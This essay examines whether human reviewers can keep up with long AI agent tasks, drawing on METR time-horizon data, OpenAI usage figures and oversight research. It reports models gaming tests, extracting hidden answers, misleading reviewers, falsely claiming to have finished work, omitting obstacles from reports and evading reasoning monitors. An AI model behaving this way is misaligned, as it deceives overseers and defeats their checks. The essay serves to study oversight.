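| What changes | Best size (hours) | Evaluation limit (hours) | Undetected errors in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 4.5 | 4 | 0.9 |
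| Better assistance halves b | 4.5 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Errors get harder to see and b doubles | 2.2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Half as many errors, but b doubles | 3.2 | 2 | 1.3 |

A more accurate agent doesn't change the evaluation limit, because the miss rate is a share of the errors the agent makes. That is a weakness in the rule, since people care about how many errors get through. Suppose the group can accept one undetected error inside the pieces of the whole job. If the agent makes four errors, the reviewer can miss a quarter of them, and the pieces can be four hours long. If it makes two, she can miss half, and the pieces can be nine hours long. If b also doubles, the limit drops to four and a half hours.

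The formula also assumes that joins cause as many errors as before. An agent that keeps track of the whole project may make fewer mistakes at the joins too. If j and λ both halve, the best task size stays the same, though fewer errors get through.

### How fast is the work growing?

Researchers know much more about what agents can do than about how b changes. METR measures agents' ability by time horizon, usually at a 50 per cent success rate. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the old tasks. At 89 days the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, and at 109 days about tenfold.

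With the models unchanged, the new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Going by length alone, models should now be able to complete the 40-hour reproduction.

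Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises with length. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

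The doubling time is also more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences in speed between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92.

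A further objection matters more for the evaluation limit. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours tidy work. He compares the charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes are much shorter. He writes that at an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

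Results on METR's newer tasks are similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

So agents seem to be improving fastest on the work that is easiest to check. Programs check much of that work, so a person's evaluation limit hardly matters there. Agents are still weaker where people are the only judges, so the gap between what agents can do and what a reviewer can judge may be widening more slowly than the headline horizons suggest.

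### One model with three horizons

Even automated test results can be hard to interpret on long tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

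The model's 50 per cent horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication. METR said that this did not change its conclusions.)

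The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That gap comes from a decision about scoring, and it equals more than a year of progress at a doubling every 89 days. Even the lowest figure could still be too high, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects.

METR's staff had automatic scoring and were looking for cheating, but the reviewer of a 40-hour reproduction has no automatic scorer. If a model takes the published score from the paper and works backwards to it, that is quite similar to extracting the expected answer.

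METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models seem to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A fall in the number of detected cases isn't enough to tell whether models are cheating less or people are catching less of it.

### Do the remaining errors get harder to see?

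The most direct evidence that training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch comes from a 2024 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, training made them better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's miss rate, the rate at which they approved wrong outputs, rose by 24 per cent on the questions and 18 per cent on the programs.

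Those models were small and are now old, and the reviewers were in a hurry. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is for a current agent and a careful reviewer.

Work can also become harder to judge when the model isn't trained to win people's approval. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described an OpenAI experiment in which people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a primary-school maths problem was right. The team trained a model only to get correct answers, which gave it no incentive to mislead people or to be clear. As training went on, people became worse at judging its solutions.

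The 2026 figures measure how often models try to pass off bad work, not how often people fall for it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites two figures from developers' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the only honest response to an impossible task is to report failure. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, partly because current models often state their intentions in their reasoning.

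That advantage may be shrinking. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In the reproduction, a known obstacle might be that a tenth of the dataset failed to download. If the report doesn't mention it, nothing there prompts the reviewer to check, and she has to think of counting the files herself.

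The same paper from the AI Security Institute gives several reasons to expect more of this. One is that agents make mistakes that people don't. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so reviewers have little practice looking for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could recognise a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check.

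Another reason is that selection for approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. A third is that agents produce research faster, which means more errors in total and more pressure to review quickly. More capable agents can also design more elaborate experiments, and eventually they may use concepts that people can't follow. If they start to invent the measures people use to judge research, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that relies on it.

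However, a reviewer's miss rate can rise even when fewer errors get past her. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and the reviewer misses 5 per cent of the obvious ones and 60 per cent of the subtle ones, or 16 in all. A better model makes the same 20 subtle errors but only 20 obvious ones, and she misses 13 of those 40. Her miss rate has doubled, from 16 to about 33 per cent, because all the errors the better model avoided were obvious ones.

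If the group set a fixed maximum for the share of errors that reviewers miss, it would respond to the better model by cutting the work into smaller pieces. It would do better to track the number of undetected errors. That number also rose in the 2024 experiment, because people approved more wrong answers from models that were no better at the tasks.

### Who checks all the work?

OpenAI has published some of the few figures on how well agents do in a company's everyday research. In September 2026, it reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by November the agents were completing 35 per cent of research tasks of that length on their own, up from 13 per cent in March, and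 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 per cent.

Success rates varied more between kinds of work than between those two lengths. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72 per cent of technical questions, but only 29 per cent of tasks that involved building environments to train or evaluate models and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise since March may not be due to better models alone.

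Agent work per person has grown much faster than the success rate. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as one agent workday. Each researcher's daily use rose from half an agent workday to 5.7, or about 46 hours. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

A researcher who spent an eight-hour day checking her agents' work would now have ten and a half minutes for each hour they ran, down from two hours. Some of that running time needs little review, such as when an agent watches a training run, and an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of skilled human work. But the evaluation limit depends on how much time a reviewer has. If agents produce eleven times as much and nobody hires more reviewers, the limit on each piece of work falls even if the errors are no harder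 to see.

OpenAI's researchers thought they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Reviewers need these skills most. One researcher doubted that people would remain better for long at choosing directions.

Choosing research that a benchmark can score is one way to reduce the reviewers' work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, sent it to a separate evaluator, and tried again after receiving the score.

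The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

It then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions together and takes the nth root. If a method achieves 80 per cent of the possible improvement on three benchmarks and none on a fourth, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't score well by improving results on three benchmarks and ignoring the fourth.

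Chen and colleagues added other safeguards. The agents never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in a short paper before they knew its result, so that they couldn't invent an explanation afterwards. A second copy of the same model read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, tested whether the improvement was real.

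On that hidden benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

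Here people assigned as much as 240 hours of agent time as a single task. They could do this because the result was a number, and because they had chosen behaviours that existing benchmarks measure fairly well. Someone still has to decide whether a benchmark for deception measures deception. The copy of the model that reads the code may also share the blind spots of the agents that wrote it.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the other sort of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, and the papers' original authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but these judges had already worked on the same questions, which made them unusually well placed to see what was wrong. Few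 groups will have a reviewer like that for each thing an agent produces.

### What to do with work beyond the limit

When an agent can do more than a reviewer can judge, people can keep each piece of work small, improve the checking, or train the agent on work they can check and trust that it behaves the same way on the rest.

Small pieces are the easiest of these to adopt, but their disadvantage grows with every new model. If the reviewer's limit stays at four hours while the agent's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the longest job the agent can manage grows from ten times her limit to about a hundred times in a year. The group still benefits when the agent makes fewer errors in each four-hour piece. It benefits much less from the agent's ability to plan the whole project, and it gets no help with questions that can't be split into pieces.

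Better checking keeps more of that benefit. In his 2024 talk, Leike gave an optimistic argument that checking can improve at the same pace as the agents. Developers can build the monitor from a model as capable as the agent. If bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, and the monitor uses all its ability, it should catch most of the bad behaviour of an agent of similar size.

Both conditions are hard to meet, and a reviewer needs more than a good monitor. Leike also described a test in which people had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. They did better on average with OpenAI's bug-finding critic, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike called the verdict a resounding "maybe".

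Developers can also train models to write work that is easier to check. In the maths experiment, the OpenAI team did this with three models:

- An honest solver tried to find the right answer and convince a checker that it was right.
- A sneaky solver tried to convince the checker of a wrong answer.
- The checker, a smaller model, tried to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

As training went on, people judged the solutions more accurately and in less time, although the training had used only the small checker, not people. But the solver performed well below what the model could have achieved with ordinary training. Leike thought the team's mistake was to make the model do all its thinking in a form the checker could follow. The model could instead think freely and then write up a clear solution, but the team had not tried this. For the reproduction, that would mean letting the agent work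 as it likes and then rewarding it for a codebase in which a reviewer can quickly find the decisions that matter.

### Trusting what nobody can check

The remaining option is generalisation. A group might train an agent on hundreds of four-hour tasks that reviewers can judge, then give it 40-hour tasks that they can't, hoping it will be just as careful. In his 2024 talk, Leike described the most extreme version, in which developers collect some feedback from people and "hope for the best". He was sceptical of it but thought researchers should run the experiment.

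Researchers at OpenAI, Leike among them, looked for a way to study the problem before people are in that position. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable AI. The method, weak-to-strong generalisation, has four steps:

1. Train the small model on one half of a dataset, with correct labels.
2. Have it label the other half, where it will make mistakes.
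3. Train the large model on those flawed labels.
4. Compare the large model with the small one, and with a copy of the large model that has trained on correct labels.

If the large model only copies its supervisor, it will repeat the supervisor's mistakes. If it works out what the supervisor was trying to teach, it will do better. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

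(large model with flawed labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

For example, suppose the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the large model is right 80 per cent of the time when trained on correct labels. If the large model is right 72 per cent of the time after learning from the small one, it has recovered 12 of the 20 percentage points, or 60 per cent of the gap.

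On a range of language tasks, large models outperformed the small models that supervised them, even when the large models had used 10,000 times as much computing power in pretraining. But they did little better than their supervisors at reward modelling, which Leike cared more about because RLHF depends on it.

He took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. If people become the weak supervisors, the models they train may end up far less useful than they could be. He added that this was an argument by analogy, since people are not small models. The concern here is wasted ability, which is separate from the concern that a model will deceive its supervisors.

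Leike wrote in the post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using weak-to-strong generalisation means taking a "leap of faith" whenever nobody can check the result. A model more capable than people would probably know when they were taking that leap, and that would be a natural time for it to betray them. Leike said he was not a fan of taking the leap, but he still saw uses for the method. For instance, people could train an agent with the help of AI assistants and use a second model, trained by weak-to-strong generalisation, to look for disagreements.

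He thought of this as one of many consistency checks. A model's answer to a whole question should match its answers to the parts, and rewording the question shouldn't change the answer. Each extra check makes it harder to keep up a lie. With enough checks, a model would have to be either truthful or an extremely consistent liar, and people could hope that it wasn't capable of lying that consistently.

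In the same post, Leike roughly estimated how far such methods might reach. He wanted to supervise models up to 10,000 times beyond human level, measured by effective computing power in pretraining. He expected to gain a factor of 10 to 100 because judging is easier than doing, and perhaps another factor of 10 from a simple form of weak-to-strong generalisation. Scalable oversight or something else would have to supply the remaining factor of 10 to 100. He called the target an educated guess with large error bars.

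Some data supports one part of the estimate. In OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the gap between what its hired labellers could write and what they could judge was worth a factor of 100 to 1,000. That advantage is large but fixed, and developers use it up as they build more capable models.

Some people are more hopeful about generalisation than Leike was. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* discusses the suggestion that models will learn to do hard-to-judge work if developers keep training them on a widening range of tasks with verifiable answers. One argument for this is that models already write well, even though no program can mark an essay. The paper replies that people can judge writing reliably, so models could learn it from ordinary feedback. Citing Leike in 2025, it says there has been minimal progress on training agents to do work that people judge badly. METR's November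 results, in which models lagged on tasks that need judgement, also suggest that skill at checkable work has not fully carried over so far.

The deeper difficulty is knowing whether an agent trained on tasks people can check has also become good at tasks they can't. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't judge such designs well, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent can become excellent at predicting their results without getting any better at designing experiments. To find out, the developers would have to evaluate its designs, which they can't do well. They need either a theory good enough to predict how training will generalise or a better way to judge the designs.

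It would help if the group had an expert redo a small sample of the agent's 40-hour reproductions from scratch. If she redid 35 and found that the agent had got every one right, she would have spent 1,400 hours, and the 95 per cent interval for the share of flawed reproductions would still run up to almost 10 per cent. She would have to start again when the next model came out. The result would also mean little if the agent could tell which jobs she was going to redo.
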